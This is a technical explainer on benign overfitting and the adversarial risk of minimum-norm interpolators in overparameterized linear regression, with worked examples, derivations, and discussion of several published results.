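# Adversarial risk of minimum-norm interpolators in overparameterized linear regression

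## What is a minimum-norm interpolator, and when is fitting noise harmless?

Linear regression predicts a number y as a weighted sum of a list x of d features, with weights estimated from n training examples. When d exceeds n, the model is overparameterized, and many weight vectors fit every training label exactly, including its measurement noise. A predictor that does this is an interpolator, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one whose weight vector has the smallest Euclidean (l2) norm. Its standard risk is its expected squared error on a new input, measured against the noiseless target. Its adversarial risk is the same error when an adversary can first shift that input slightly.

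Deep neural networks often fit noisy training sets perfectly and still predict well, although statisticians long thought that a perfect fit to noisy labels was a sign of a poor predictor. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, characterized when the same thing happens in linear regression. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, later proved that an adversary can do great damage to these same linear predictors. Both results depend on where in the weight vector the noise ends up.

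### One model, many exact fits

The labels follow yᵢ = xᵢ·θ + εᵢ for i = 1, …, n, where θ is the true weight vector and the noise terms εᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. An interpolator is any w with Xw = y, a system of n equations in d unknowns. If w is a solution, so is w + v for every v with Xv = 0, and these v form a space of dimension at least d − n.

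Suppose there is one training example with two features, x = (2, 1), and label y = 5. Every weight vector on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits the example, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (1, 3). The shortest is (2, 1), which has length √5 ≈ 2.24 and is a multiple of x.

That is no accident. Any w splits into a combination of the training inputs and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder changes no training prediction and only adds length, so the shortest interpolator has none. Writing θ̂ = Xᵀa and solving XXᵀa = y gives the closed form

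θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

provided that no training input is a combination of the others. The n × n matrix XXᵀ, which holds the inner products of the training inputs with each other, is their Gram matrix.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train such models, reaches the same vector when started from zero, even though nothing in it penalizes large weights. Each step replaces w with w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw), where η is the step size, and so adds a linear combination of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a linear combination of those inputs. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses this to give a short proof that the limit is θ̂. For a small enough step size, the iteration converges to a least-squares solution, and θ̂ is the only one that is a linear combination of the training inputs. The survey *Deep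 learning* (2021) notes that from another starting point, gradient descent finds the interpolator nearest to that point.

The minimum-norm interpolator θ̂ is also the limit of the ridge regression solution as the penalty λ shrinks to zero. Ridge regression minimizes (1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ controls how strongly long weight vectors are penalized, and its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y. For a small positive λ, gradient descent on this objective ends within a distance of order λ from θ̂ wherever it starts, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

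### Errors count in proportion to variance

Suppose the inputs have mean zero. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, each of which is the variance of the inputs along one direction. (A λ without a subscript always means the ridge penalty.) In coordinates along these directions, the standard risk is

λ₁(θ̂₁ − θ₁)² + λ₂(θ̂₂ − θ₂)² + … + λ_d(θ̂_d − θ_d)².

A wrong weight on a direction in which inputs barely vary adds little to the average prediction error. Benign overfitting is possible only because of this. But an adversary can exploit the same wrong weights by moving inputs along those directions further than they naturally vary.

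Because θ̂ is linear in the labels, it splits into a part from Xθ and a part from the noise, and the average risk splits into a bias (error from signal missing in the estimate) and a variance (error from fitted noise). Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, build intuition from two extremes. With only k features and k much smaller than n, ordinary least squares recovers the signal, and noise adds about σ²k/n to the risk. With d much larger than n and equal variance in every direction, a new input is almost orthogonal to all the training inputs, so fitting their noise barely changes its prediction and adds only about σ²n/d to the risk. But the data then measure θ in very few directions. For n = 100 and d = 10,000, noise adds about 0.01σ² to the risk, while the estimate misses about 99% of the squared length of θ.

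A useful interpolator has to combine the two regimes. Tsigler and Bartlett give an example with 60 noisy samples of the curve cos(3x), using the features cos(x), cos(2x), cos(3x) and so on. Three features give the best fit, and 50 overfit. With 2,000 equally weighted features, the minimum-norm interpolator passes through all 60 points but is roughly zero elsewhere. Dividing the m-th feature by m fixes this, because the low-frequency features then fit the signal and the high-frequency features fit the noise.

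As the ratio γ = d/n rises towards 1, noise increases the risk more and more. Beyond 1 the risk can fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Hastie and colleagues attribute this second fall to lower variance, because with more columns in X the minimum-norm solution can spread the same labels over more weights, which makes its norm smaller.

### Counting the directions in the tail

Real spectra seldom divide neatly into strong and weak directions, so the theory needs a rule for where to cut. Bartlett and colleagues use two effective ranks, which count how many directions remain after the first k:

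r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / ((λₖ₊₁)² + (λₖ₊₂)² + …)

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining eigenvalues. If they are uneven, both ranks are smaller, and r_k is never larger than R_k. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, r_0 = 8/4 = 2 and R_0 = 64/20 = 3.2. Removing the 4 leaves four equal eigenvalues, so r_1 = R_1 = 4.

The critical index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant. The directions up to k* form the head, and those after it form the tail. The tail energy T is the sum of the tail's eigenvalues.

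Suppose n = 100, with five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. Before any directions are removed, r_0 = (5 + 10)/1 = 15, far below n. As the strong directions are removed, r_k stays below 15 until all five are gone, when it jumps to r_5 = 10/0.001 = 10,000. So k* = 5, T = 10 and R_5 = 10,000. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues leaves b as an unspecified constant above 1, but the jump is so large here that every b between 1 and 100 gives the same k*.

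### What the noise costs

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs become vectors of independent components after a rotation and rescaling, and that neither inputs nor noise have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If k* is smaller than a certain constant fraction of n, the noise then contributes to the standard risk about

σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*).

"About" means up to constant factors in both directions, so the expected risk cannot fall below a fixed fraction of this quantity. If k* exceeds a certain constant fraction of n, the expected risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ², and the overfitting is not benign. In the running example, the formula gives σ²(0.05 + 0.01) = 0.06σ², which is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

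The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R_k* comes from the tail and can be explained by the tail's Gram matrix, which is computed from the training inputs with their head coordinates removed. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one truncated input, which averages T. The other entries are inner products between different truncated inputs, which are relatively small when the inputs vary along many more than n directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when r_k ≥ bn, all eigenvalues of this matrix lie within a constant factor of T, except with a probability exponentially small in n.

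So the tail's Gram matrix is roughly T times the identity, and a rough calculation recovers the second term. The noise puts weights of about Xᵀε/T on the tail. The weight along tail direction i is a sum of n terms, each with variance λᵢσ²/T², so its expected square is nλᵢσ²/T². The standard risk multiplies this by another factor of λᵢ. Summing over the tail gives nσ²/T² times the sum of the squared tail eigenvalues, which equals σ²n/R_k*.

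### The tail as a built-in ridge penalty

The same approximation determines what happens to the signal. Put T times the identity in place of the tail's Gram matrix in the closed form, and the head weights become

X_headᵀ(X_head X_headᵀ + T·I)⁻¹y.

This is the ridge solution on the head alone, with penalty λ = T/n. The many weak features create this penalty, even though the analyst imposes none. *Deep learning* calls this effect self-induced regularization, to distinguish it from the bias that comes from gradient descent.

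Ridge regression shrinks weights. A penalty of T/n multiplies the weight on head direction i by roughly λᵢ/(λᵢ + T/n), so the weight falls short by about θᵢ(T/n)/λᵢ when T/n is small next to λᵢ. Squaring the shortfall and multiplying by λᵢ gives that direction's share of the risk. The sharp bias bound of Tsigler and Bartlett has this form:

(T/n)² · (sum of θᵢ²/λᵢ over the head) + (sum of λᵢθᵢ² over the tail).

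The second sum appears because the interpolator recovers almost none of the signal in the tail. In the running example, let θ have length 1 and lie entirely in the head. Then T/n = 0.1, the head weights shrink by about 9%, and the bound on the bias is 0.01. The earlier bound of Bartlett and colleagues, of order ‖θ‖²λ₁√(r_0/n) here, gives 0.39 with constants ignored. Because of this gap, the refined bound is the better guide to when the interpolator recovers the signal.

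Tsigler and Bartlett also drop the requirement of independent components and instead assume directly that the eigenvalues of the tail's Gram matrix lie within a constant factor of each other. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For example, independently multiplying each input by √2 or 0 with equal probability leaves the covariance unchanged, but makes about half the training inputs zero, so the Gram matrix has no inverse. The matching lower bound on the bias is an average over random signs of the coordinates of θ, so the bias for a particular θ may be smaller.

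The ridge interpretation seems to be more than an analogy, because the built-in penalty can be so strong that the best explicit penalty is negative. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that this happens when the noise and the tail signal are small and the effective rank jumps to far more than n.

### Two demands that pull against each other

Overfitting is benign when the standard risk tends to zero as n grows. Following Tsigler and Bartlett, Hao and Zhang require k*/n, n/R_k* and both terms of the bias bound to tend to zero. Apart from the conditions on the size of the head and any signal in the tail, this places two requirements on the tail. It must extend over many more than n directions, so that it dilutes the noise. Its energy per training example, T/n, must also be small compared with the variances of the head directions that carry the signal, or the built-in penalty will shrink the signal toward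 zero.

Changing the tail of the running example can make each requirement fail separately. The figures below come from substituting three invented spectra into the two bounds, with constants dropped and b = 2. In every row, n = 100, five directions have variance 1, and θ is a unit vector in their span.

| Weak directions | T/n | k* | Noise cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with variance 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.06σ² | 0.01 |
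| 400 with variance 0.025 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30σ² | 0.01 |
| 10,000 with variance 0.1 | 10.05 | 0 | 0.01σ² | 1 |

With 400 weak directions and the same total variance, the noise is spread over too few directions, and the error it causes rises fivefold. With 10,000 directions of variance 0.1, the noise is spread widely enough, but most of the signal is lost. The total variance of the weak directions is so large that r_0 exceeds 200, so k* falls to 0 and the five strong directions count as part of the tail. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of about 10, which would shrink each of the five strong weights to about an eleventh of its true value.

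Bartlett and colleagues find that how often both demands hold together depends heavily on whether the dimension is finite. For a fixed infinite spectrum λᵢ = 1/(i^α · ln^β(i + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, that is, only if the eigenvalues decay just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much looser in finite dimension. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially and a small constant variance ϵ is added to each of d directions, overfitting is benign when d grows faster than n and the total added variance ϵd grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n. If ϵd were exponentially small, the decaying eigenvalues would stand out above the added variance in a number of directions proportional to n, and k* would be too large. Bartlett and colleagues therefore take the typical setting for benign overfitting to be a space of very high but finite dimension,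 with small eigenvalues that are constant or decay slowly.

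## How is adversarial risk defined and computed for a linear model?

The conditions for benign overfitting concern unperturbed inputs. Suppose an adversary sees each new input x and can replace it with x + δ before the model predicts, where the size of δ in a fixed norm is at most α, the attack radius. An l2 attack limits the Euclidean length of δ, so a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. An l-infinity attack limits each feature separately, so all of them can move by up to α at once. For a linear model, the best attack has a simple formula in both cases, and the extra error it causes depends on θ̂ only through a single norm.

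### The worst change to a single input

Let e = x·(θ̂ − θ) be the error on the untouched input. After the attack the error is

(x + δ)·θ̂ − x·θ = e + δ·θ̂,

so the adversary controls only the term δ·θ̂. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

|δ·θ̂| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖θ̂‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |vᵢ|^p, and ‖v‖_∞ is the largest |vᵢ|. The norm with index q is the dual of the attack's norm. For an l2 attack, it is also the l2 norm, and the inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. For an l-infinity attack, it is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and the inequality follows directly because each feature can contribute at most α|θ̂ᵢ| to δ·θ̂.

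The error after the attack therefore has size at most |e| + α‖θ̂‖_q. The adversary reaches this limit with the following choices, where ± stands for the sign of e:

- for an l2 attack, δ = ±αθ̂/‖θ̂‖₂, a step of length α along the weight vector;
- for an l-infinity attack, δᵢ = ±α·sign(θ̂ᵢ), the full allowance on every feature;
- for any other p between 1 and infinity, δᵢ proportional to ±sign(θ̂ᵢ)|θ̂ᵢ|^(q/p), scaled so that δ has size α.

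To check the last choice, note that q/p = q − 1. Before scaling, δ·θ̂ has size ‖θ̂‖_q^q and δ has size ‖θ̂‖_q^(q−1), so each unit of attack changes the prediction by ‖θ̂‖_q. The worst squared error at x is thus

(|x·(θ̂ − θ)| + α‖θ̂‖_q)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the formula this way, with the noisy label in place of x·θ.

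As an invented example, let θ̂ = (3, −4), θ = (2.5, −4), x = (1, 1) and α = 0.1. The model predicts −1 and the target is −1.5, so e = 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The l2 norm of θ̂ is 5, and the best l2 attack, δ = (0.06, −0.08), raises the prediction by 0.5 and the squared error to 1. The l1 norm of θ̂ is 7, and the best l-infinity attack, δ = (0.1, −0.1), raises the prediction by 0.7 and the squared error to 1.44. Part of the difference is due to the second δ being longer, with a Euclidean length of about 0.14 compared with 0.1, so attacks with the same α are not equally strong in the two norms.

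The best attack is the same for every input except for its sign, so the adversary only needs to know θ̂ and whether the model's prediction is too high or too low. Nonlinear models lack this property, but the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a common attack on neural networks, uses the same construction. As Ribeiro and Schön point out, it replaces the network with a linear approximation and then applies the l-infinity attack above.

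### A bound within a factor of two

Write R for the standard risk, the average of e² over new inputs. Expanding the square and averaging gives

adversarial risk = R + 2α‖θ̂‖_q · (average of |e|) + α²‖θ̂‖_q².

The middle term is never negative, and the average of |e| is at most √R, by Jensen's inequality. So

R + α²‖θ̂‖_q² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R + α‖θ̂‖_q)² ≤ 2(R + α²‖θ̂‖_q²),

where the last step uses (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². This is the bound of Ribeiro and Schön: the adversarial risk lies between one and two times the sum of the standard risk and α²‖θ̂‖_q². It holds for any input distribution with finite R. Hao and Zhang use the l2 case and see in it a reason to consider ridge regression, which penalizes exactly the squared l2 norm.

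The lower bound is also the risk under an adversary who knows θ̂ but guesses the sign of e by tossing a coin. The squared error is then (e + α‖θ̂‖_q)² half the time and (e − α‖θ̂‖_q)² the other half. The cross terms cancel, so the average is R + α²‖θ̂‖_q². Knowing the sign can therefore at most double this risk.

The bound is often tighter than a factor of two. If √R and α‖θ̂‖_q differ by a factor of ten, for example, the upper limit (√R + α‖θ̂‖_q)² is only about 20% above the lower one. The factor also matters little for questions about growth, because as long as the standard risk stays bounded, the adversarial risk goes to infinity exactly when α‖θ̂‖_q does. An attack on a linear model can therefore be analyzed through the standard risk and a norm of the weights, both of which statisticians already know how to study.

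### The exact value for Gaussian inputs

If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, then e is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and is itself Gaussian, with variance R. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π)·√R, or about 0.80√R. Putting this into the expansion gives an exact formula:

adversarial risk = R + 2√(2/π)·α·√R·‖θ̂‖_q + α²‖θ̂‖_q².

The input covariance matters only through R. The middle term is at most √(2/π) times the sum of the other two, so for Gaussian inputs the factor of 2 in the general bound improves to about 1.80.

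If R = 0.01, ‖θ̂‖_q = 2 and α = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the exact Gaussian value is 0.082, and the upper bounds are 0.09 and 0.10. If the inputs were distributed so that the model was nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, the adversarial risk would be closer to 0.05, because the average of |e| would be far below √R.

The formula appears in several versions. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derive it for l2 attacks and features of equal variance in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) also consider l2 attacks but allow any well-conditioned covariance in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) state the version for arbitrary covariances and attack norms as a lemma in *Robust Linear Regression* and credit it to their own earlier work.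 Xing, Zhang and Cheng measure the prediction's error against x·θ, while the other two papers measure it against the noisy label.

### What should count as the right answer?

Adversarial risk compares the prediction at x + δ with a reference value. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions for classifiers by whether this reference is the model's own prediction at x, the true answer at x, or the true answer at x + δ. Their definitions carry over to other loss functions, and in regression the reference can also be the noisy label.

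If the risk is measured against the noisy label y = x·θ + ε instead of x·θ, R + σ² replaces R in the formulas, so the risk is at least σ². Subtracting σ² does not recover the risk against x·θ, because the noise also enters the cross term. In the numerical example above, with Gaussian noise and σ² = 1, the risk against the noisy label is 1.37. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.37, whereas the risk against x·θ is 0.082.

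Hao and Zhang compare predictions with the unperturbed target x·θ, and also average over the training labels and over random signs of the coordinates of θ. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the unperturbed target, defining adversarial risk as the largest squared gap between the estimate at the perturbed input and the true function at the original input.

If the reference is instead the target at the perturbed input, the error becomes (x + δ)·(θ̂ − θ). The derivation is the same, with ‖θ̂ − θ‖_q in place of ‖θ̂‖_q. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this kind of definition as the default for classifiers because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the perturbed input. The two references are equal if small changes to the input never change the true answer. This is plausible for photographs and their labels, but a linear target can change by as much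 as α‖θ‖_q.

The appropriate reference depends on what the adversary changes. If someone falsifies the blood-pressure reading in a patient's file, the right prediction is still the one for the patient's true pressure, so x·θ is the sensible target. If someone gives the patient a drug that alters the pressure itself, the right prediction changes too.

A fourth approach restricts the adversary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), a change to the input counts as adversarial only if a reference classifier still assigns the input to the same class. For linear models, the equivalent is to allow only changes orthogonal to θ. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues adopted this restriction from earlier work. They require both θ·δ = 0 and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is the attack radius, and call such changes consistent. The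 true answer is then the same at x and x + δ, so either can serve as the reference. An l2 attack can exploit only θ̂⊥, the part of θ̂ orthogonal to θ. Their theorem for features of equal variance has the same form as the Gaussian formula, but it replaces the squared weight norm with a smaller quantity, the standard risk minus the squared error along θ. When every feature has unit variance, this quantity is the squared length of θ̂⊥.

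The table applies each definition to the two-dimensional example under an l2 attack with α = 0.1, using y = −2 as the noisy label.

| Reference for the prediction at x + δ | Most the attack can add to the error | Worst squared error in the example | Adversarial risk of θ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy label y | α‖θ̂‖₂ | 2.25 | σ² + 2√(2/π)·ασ‖θ‖₂ + α²‖θ‖₂² (Gaussian noise) |
| Target at x | α‖θ̂‖₂ | 1.00 | α²‖θ‖₂² |
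| Model's own prediction at x | α‖θ̂‖₂ | 0.25 | α²‖θ‖₂² |
| Target at x + δ | α‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ | 0.30 | 0 |
| Target at x, consistent changes only | α‖θ̂⊥‖₂ | 0.29 | 0 |

In one example, Dohmatob and Scetbon give the first entry of the last column as σ² + α²‖θ‖². This expression omits the cross term in their exact formula, so it is correct only up to a constant factor, which is enough for their analysis.

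Measuring error against the target at x + δ instead of the target at x can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is robust. In the earlier example with 100 noiseless examples and 10,000 features of equal variance, θ̂ recovers about 1% of the squared length of θ. An l2 attack adds only about 0.1α‖θ‖₂ to the error measured against x·θ, so θ̂ looks less sensitive to attack than the true model. Measured against the target at x + δ, the attack adds almost α‖θ‖₂, because the prediction of θ̂ barely changes when the target does.

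But the disagreement is limited, since ‖θ̂‖_q and ‖θ̂ − θ‖_q differ by at most ‖θ‖_q, by the triangle inequality. If the weights grow far beyond the size of θ, adversarial risk grows under both definitions. Consistent attacks are a partial exception because they are unaffected by growth of θ̂ along θ, but that is only one of d directions.

### Corrupted labels are a different problem

Some papers with very similar titles study an adversary that corrupts the training labels instead of the test inputs. In *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020) let the adversary choose the label errors, even with knowledge of the inputs and of θ, and measure ordinary prediction error on clean test inputs. For norms that favor sparse or low-rank solutions, they show that the root-mean-square prediction error is of the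 order of the average noise level (the length of the error vector divided by √n) once the number of parameters exceeds n by a logarithmic factor. A lower bound shows that no estimator can do better in general against label errors of that size. *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ2 interpolator* (2020) also uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of contaminated labels.

These guarantees do not carry over to attacks on inputs. The bound of Chinot and colleagues contains the norm of the shortest weight vector that fits the label errors. For the l2 norm, this vector is exactly the part of θ̂ that comes from noise. The bound multiplies its norm by a factor that depends on the inputs and can be small, so a long noise component can add little error on clean inputs. Under an input attack, however, the added error depends on the component's full length.

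### The benchmark set by the true weights

From here on, adversarial risk means the worst-case error against x·θ, as in Hao and Zhang. Under this definition, even a perfect estimate has positive risk. If θ̂ = θ, then e is zero for every input, but the risk is still α²‖θ‖₂² for an l2 attack, or α²‖θ‖_q² in general. An adversarial risk that doesn't vanish is therefore not, by itself, evidence against interpolation.

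Nor is the true model always the best possible one. Suppose the features are Gaussian with unit variance and the attack is l2, and shrink θ by a fraction s. The standard risk is then s²‖θ‖₂² and the weight norm is (1 − s)‖θ‖₂, so the adversarial risk divided by ‖θ‖₂² is

s² + 2√(2/π)·αs(1 − s) + α²(1 − s)².

For small s, this changes at the rate 2α(√(2/π) − α), so shrinking helps only if α exceeds √(2/π), about 0.80. Xing and colleagues prove that θ has the smallest adversarial risk of all weight vectors below this radius, and that predicting zero for every input is best beyond √(π/2), about 1.25. Between the two radii, a shrunken θ is best. At α = 1, the smallest achievable risk is about 0.90‖θ‖₂², only 10% below that of θ. At α = 1.25, the risk of θ is still within a factor of 1.6 of the smallest achievable, so α²‖θ‖₂² is a fair benchmark across this range.

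When the input variances are unequal, θ can stop being optimal at a much smaller attack radius. If θ lies along a single direction with variance λᵢ, the two thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25 standard deviations of the inputs in that direction, according to the formulas of Xing and colleagues. A radius that is small relative to the standard deviation in a high-variance direction can therefore be large relative to that in a low-variance one.

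An estimator's adversarial risk can stay above the benchmark, which is the true model's adversarial risk, without growing relative to it. For example, if ‖θ‖₂ = 1 and α = 0.1, the benchmark is 0.01. If the estimator's standard risk tends to zero while its l2 norm stays at 2, its adversarial risk tends to 0.04, four times the benchmark. When the standard risk tends to zero and α is fixed, the adversarial risk grows without bound relative to the benchmark only if ‖θ̂‖₂/‖θ‖₂ goes to infinity.

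The risks being compared must also be scaled the same way. Javanmard and colleagues let ‖θ‖₂² and the noise variance grow in proportion to d and divide every risk by d. Without that division, the adversarial risk of the true model in their setting would grow without limit for a fixed α, which is why Hao and Zhang object that the true model there is not robust. Their own theorem keeps ‖θ‖₂ finite and states that the adversarial risk divided by α² goes to infinity. For a fixed α and a bounded ‖θ‖₂, this means that the adversarial risk grows relative to the benchmark. If α shrinks as n grows, the ratio is harder to interpret, since it can also diverge when α² merely falls faster than the standard risk.

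## What is the exact adversarial risk when all features have equal variance?

For Gaussian inputs, the adversarial risk depends only on the standard risk, the weight norm and the attack radius. When all features have the same variance, the standard risk and the l2 norm of the minimum-norm interpolator have simple limits, so the risk under l2 attacks does too.

Hastie and colleagues let n and d grow together, with d/n tending to a fixed γ, and take features that are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Write r for ‖θ‖₂. If γ is above 1, then

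standard risk → r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

‖θ̂‖₂² → r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

The features need not be Gaussian, as long as they have a finite moment of order slightly above four. The risk depends on θ only through its length, so it doesn't matter whether θ has a few large weights or many small ones.

### Where the terms come from

With equal variances, the standard risk is ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂². Substituting y = Xθ + ε into the closed form for θ̂ gives θ̂ = Φθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Φ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X. The first term is the signal part and the second is the noise part.

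The matrix Φ projects θ onto the space spanned by the n training inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of θ. Hastie and colleagues show this by rotating θ onto each of the d coordinate axes in turn. A rotation leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so the average fraction is the same for every axis, and the d fractions add up to the trace of Φ, which is n. The signal part therefore has squared length r²/γ, and the rest of θ has squared length r²(1 − 1/γ).

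The noise part has an average squared length of σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry of this inverse is 1 divided by the squared distance from one training input to the span of the others. A Gaussian input varies in d dimensions and the other inputs span n − 1 of them, so the squared distance is about d − n. The trace sums n of these entries, so it is about n/(d − n), or 1/(γ − 1). As d falls towards n, each input is nearly a linear combination of the others, so fitting the separate noise in its label takes very large weights.

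The noise term is the same in both limits because, with equal variances, every unit of squared weight error adds one unit to the standard risk. Noise therefore cannot increase the norm of the weights without also worsening predictions on clean inputs.

### Double descent under attack

When γ < 1, θ̂ is the ordinary least squares estimator. Its standard risk tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ), and its squared norm tends to r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ). The values in the table come from substituting the limits on both sides of γ = 1 into the exact Gaussian formula, with r² = σ² = α = 1.

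| γ = d/n | Standard risk | ‖θ̂‖₂² | Adversarial risk (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.26 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 34.1 |
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 10.91 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.39 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.25 |

Like the standard risk, the adversarial risk has a double-descent shape, but its peak is much higher. At γ = 1.1 the attack multiplies the risk by 3.7, because the standard risk and the norm are both large. At γ = 100 the attack increases the risk by only 25%. If we looked only at the last column, we would conclude that the model keeps getting more robust as features are added beyond γ = 1.

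But the model becomes robust because its predictions shrink toward zero. At γ = 100, the squared norm of θ̂ is 0.02, and about half of that comes from fitting noise. A model that always predicts zero has the same error however the input is perturbed, so its adversarial risk is r² at every attack radius. In the table r² = 1, which is lower than every entry in the last column.

That is not peculiar to these numbers. The adversarial risk is at least the standard risk plus α²‖θ̂‖₂², and for γ above 1 this sum tends to

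r² + (α² − 1)r²/γ + (α² + 1)σ²/(γ − 1).

If α is 1 or more and the labels are noisy, the sum exceeds r² for every γ above 1. So against attacks of that size, predicting zero for every input has lower adversarial risk than the minimum-norm interpolator, however strong the signal.

Against weaker attacks, the interpolator can do better than predicting zero. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, the standard risk is lowest at γ = 1.81, where the adversarial risk is 4.11, compared with 5 for predicting zero. As γ increases further, the adversarial risk passes 5 at a γ of about 20, peaks at about 5.05 near γ = 90 and then falls slowly towards 5. The standard risk approaches 5 from below. The adversarial risk exceeds 5 because the cross term in the Gaussian formula shrinks only like 1/√γ, while the interpolator's advantage over predicting zero on clean inputs shrinks like 1/γ. For any fixed α above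 zero, the interpolator is therefore worse than predicting zero once γ is large enough.

As γ grows, the standard risk tends to r² instead of zero, so this is not benign overfitting. The risk stays high because the features include no high-variance directions in which the interpolator could recover the signal. The apparent gain in robustness depends on how the attack is scaled. An input with d features of variance 1 has a length of about √d, so an attack of fixed radius becomes smaller relative to the input as features are added.

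### The simulation of Ribeiro and Schön

Ribeiro and Schön combine the same limits with their upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk and compare the result with simulations. They use n = 300 training examples, r² = 2 and σ² = 1, and plot the median and quartiles of ten runs for each γ. The simulated risks closely follow the asymptotic bounds, so the limits are informative even at n = 300. Their standard risk is σ² higher than the one above because they measure error against noisy test labels.

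They point out that beyond a certain γ the standard risk rises while the adversarial risk at α = 2 continues to fall. The paper prints this turning point as γ = r/(r + σ), which must be a misprint, since that value is always below 1 and the risk in question is the one for γ above 1. Setting the derivative of the standard risk to zero gives r²/γ² = σ²/(γ − 1)², and hence

γ = r/(r − σ),

provided that r exceeds σ. Hastie and colleagues state the same minimum in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². For the simulated values it lies at γ = 3.41, whereas the printed formula gives 0.59. If r is no larger than σ, there is no minimum, and the standard risk falls towards r² from above.

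The standard risk at the minimum is r² − (r − σ)². In the simulated setting this is 1.83, only slightly below the risk of 2 from predicting zero. As γ increases from there to 100, the standard risk rises to 1.99, while the adversarial risk at α = 2, computed with the exact formula for the error against x·θ, falls from 10.1 to 2.9.

Ribeiro and Schön also observe that having more features than examples can give a lower adversarial risk than having fewer. This is true at α = 2, but the comparison makes overparameterization look better than it is. At that radius, the true weights have an adversarial risk of α²r² = 8, while predicting zero has a risk of 2. Predicting zero has the lowest adversarial risk of all weight vectors once α reaches √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. With very few features per example θ̂ approaches θ, and with very many it approaches zero, so the second descent ends below the starting point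 of the curve only if α is above 1.

### A bound for finite samples

The limits describe what happens as n and d go to infinity. Ribeiro and Schön add a bound on the norm for finite n and d. They assume that the noise and the inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian, and that rotating the inputs does not change their distribution. Then there are constants c and C such that, for every t below √γ, the inequality

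‖θ̂‖₂ ≤ r(1 + t)/√γ + σ(1 + t)/(C√γ − 1)

holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ct²n). The bound is informative only when C√γ exceeds 1. For a fixed t, the chance of an exception falls exponentially in n, whereas Ribeiro and Schön put the convergence rate under the weaker assumptions of Hastie and colleagues at n^(−1/7).

The proof bounds the signal part and the noise part separately and adds the results. The length of a random projection of θ is close to r/√γ with high probability, which gives the first term. The second term comes from the noise part, whose length is at most ‖ε‖₂ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

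This second step treats all the noise as if it lay along the worst direction of the Gram matrix, so the bound is loose near γ = 1. For Gaussian inputs and large n, C can be close to 1 and t close to 0. With r = σ = 1, the bound is then about 0.21 at γ = 100, compared with a true norm of 0.14, and 3.1 at γ = 2, compared with 1.2. The bound confirms that the l2 norm decays like 1/√γ, but the limits of Hastie and colleagues are more accurate. The l1 norm, which matters for l-infinity attacks, does not shrink in the same way.

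The stated conditions are also slightly too weak to guarantee the bound. Suppose we multiply each Gaussian input by its own random factor, drawn uniformly between 0 and √3. The new inputs satisfy both conditions and still have unit variance, but some of the n inputs will be very close to zero. Fitting the noise in the labels of those inputs requires weights whose norm grows without limit as n increases, even if γ stays fixed. The bound holds for the two examples that Ribeiro and Schön mention, Gaussian inputs and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, because the lengths of those inputs hardly vary.

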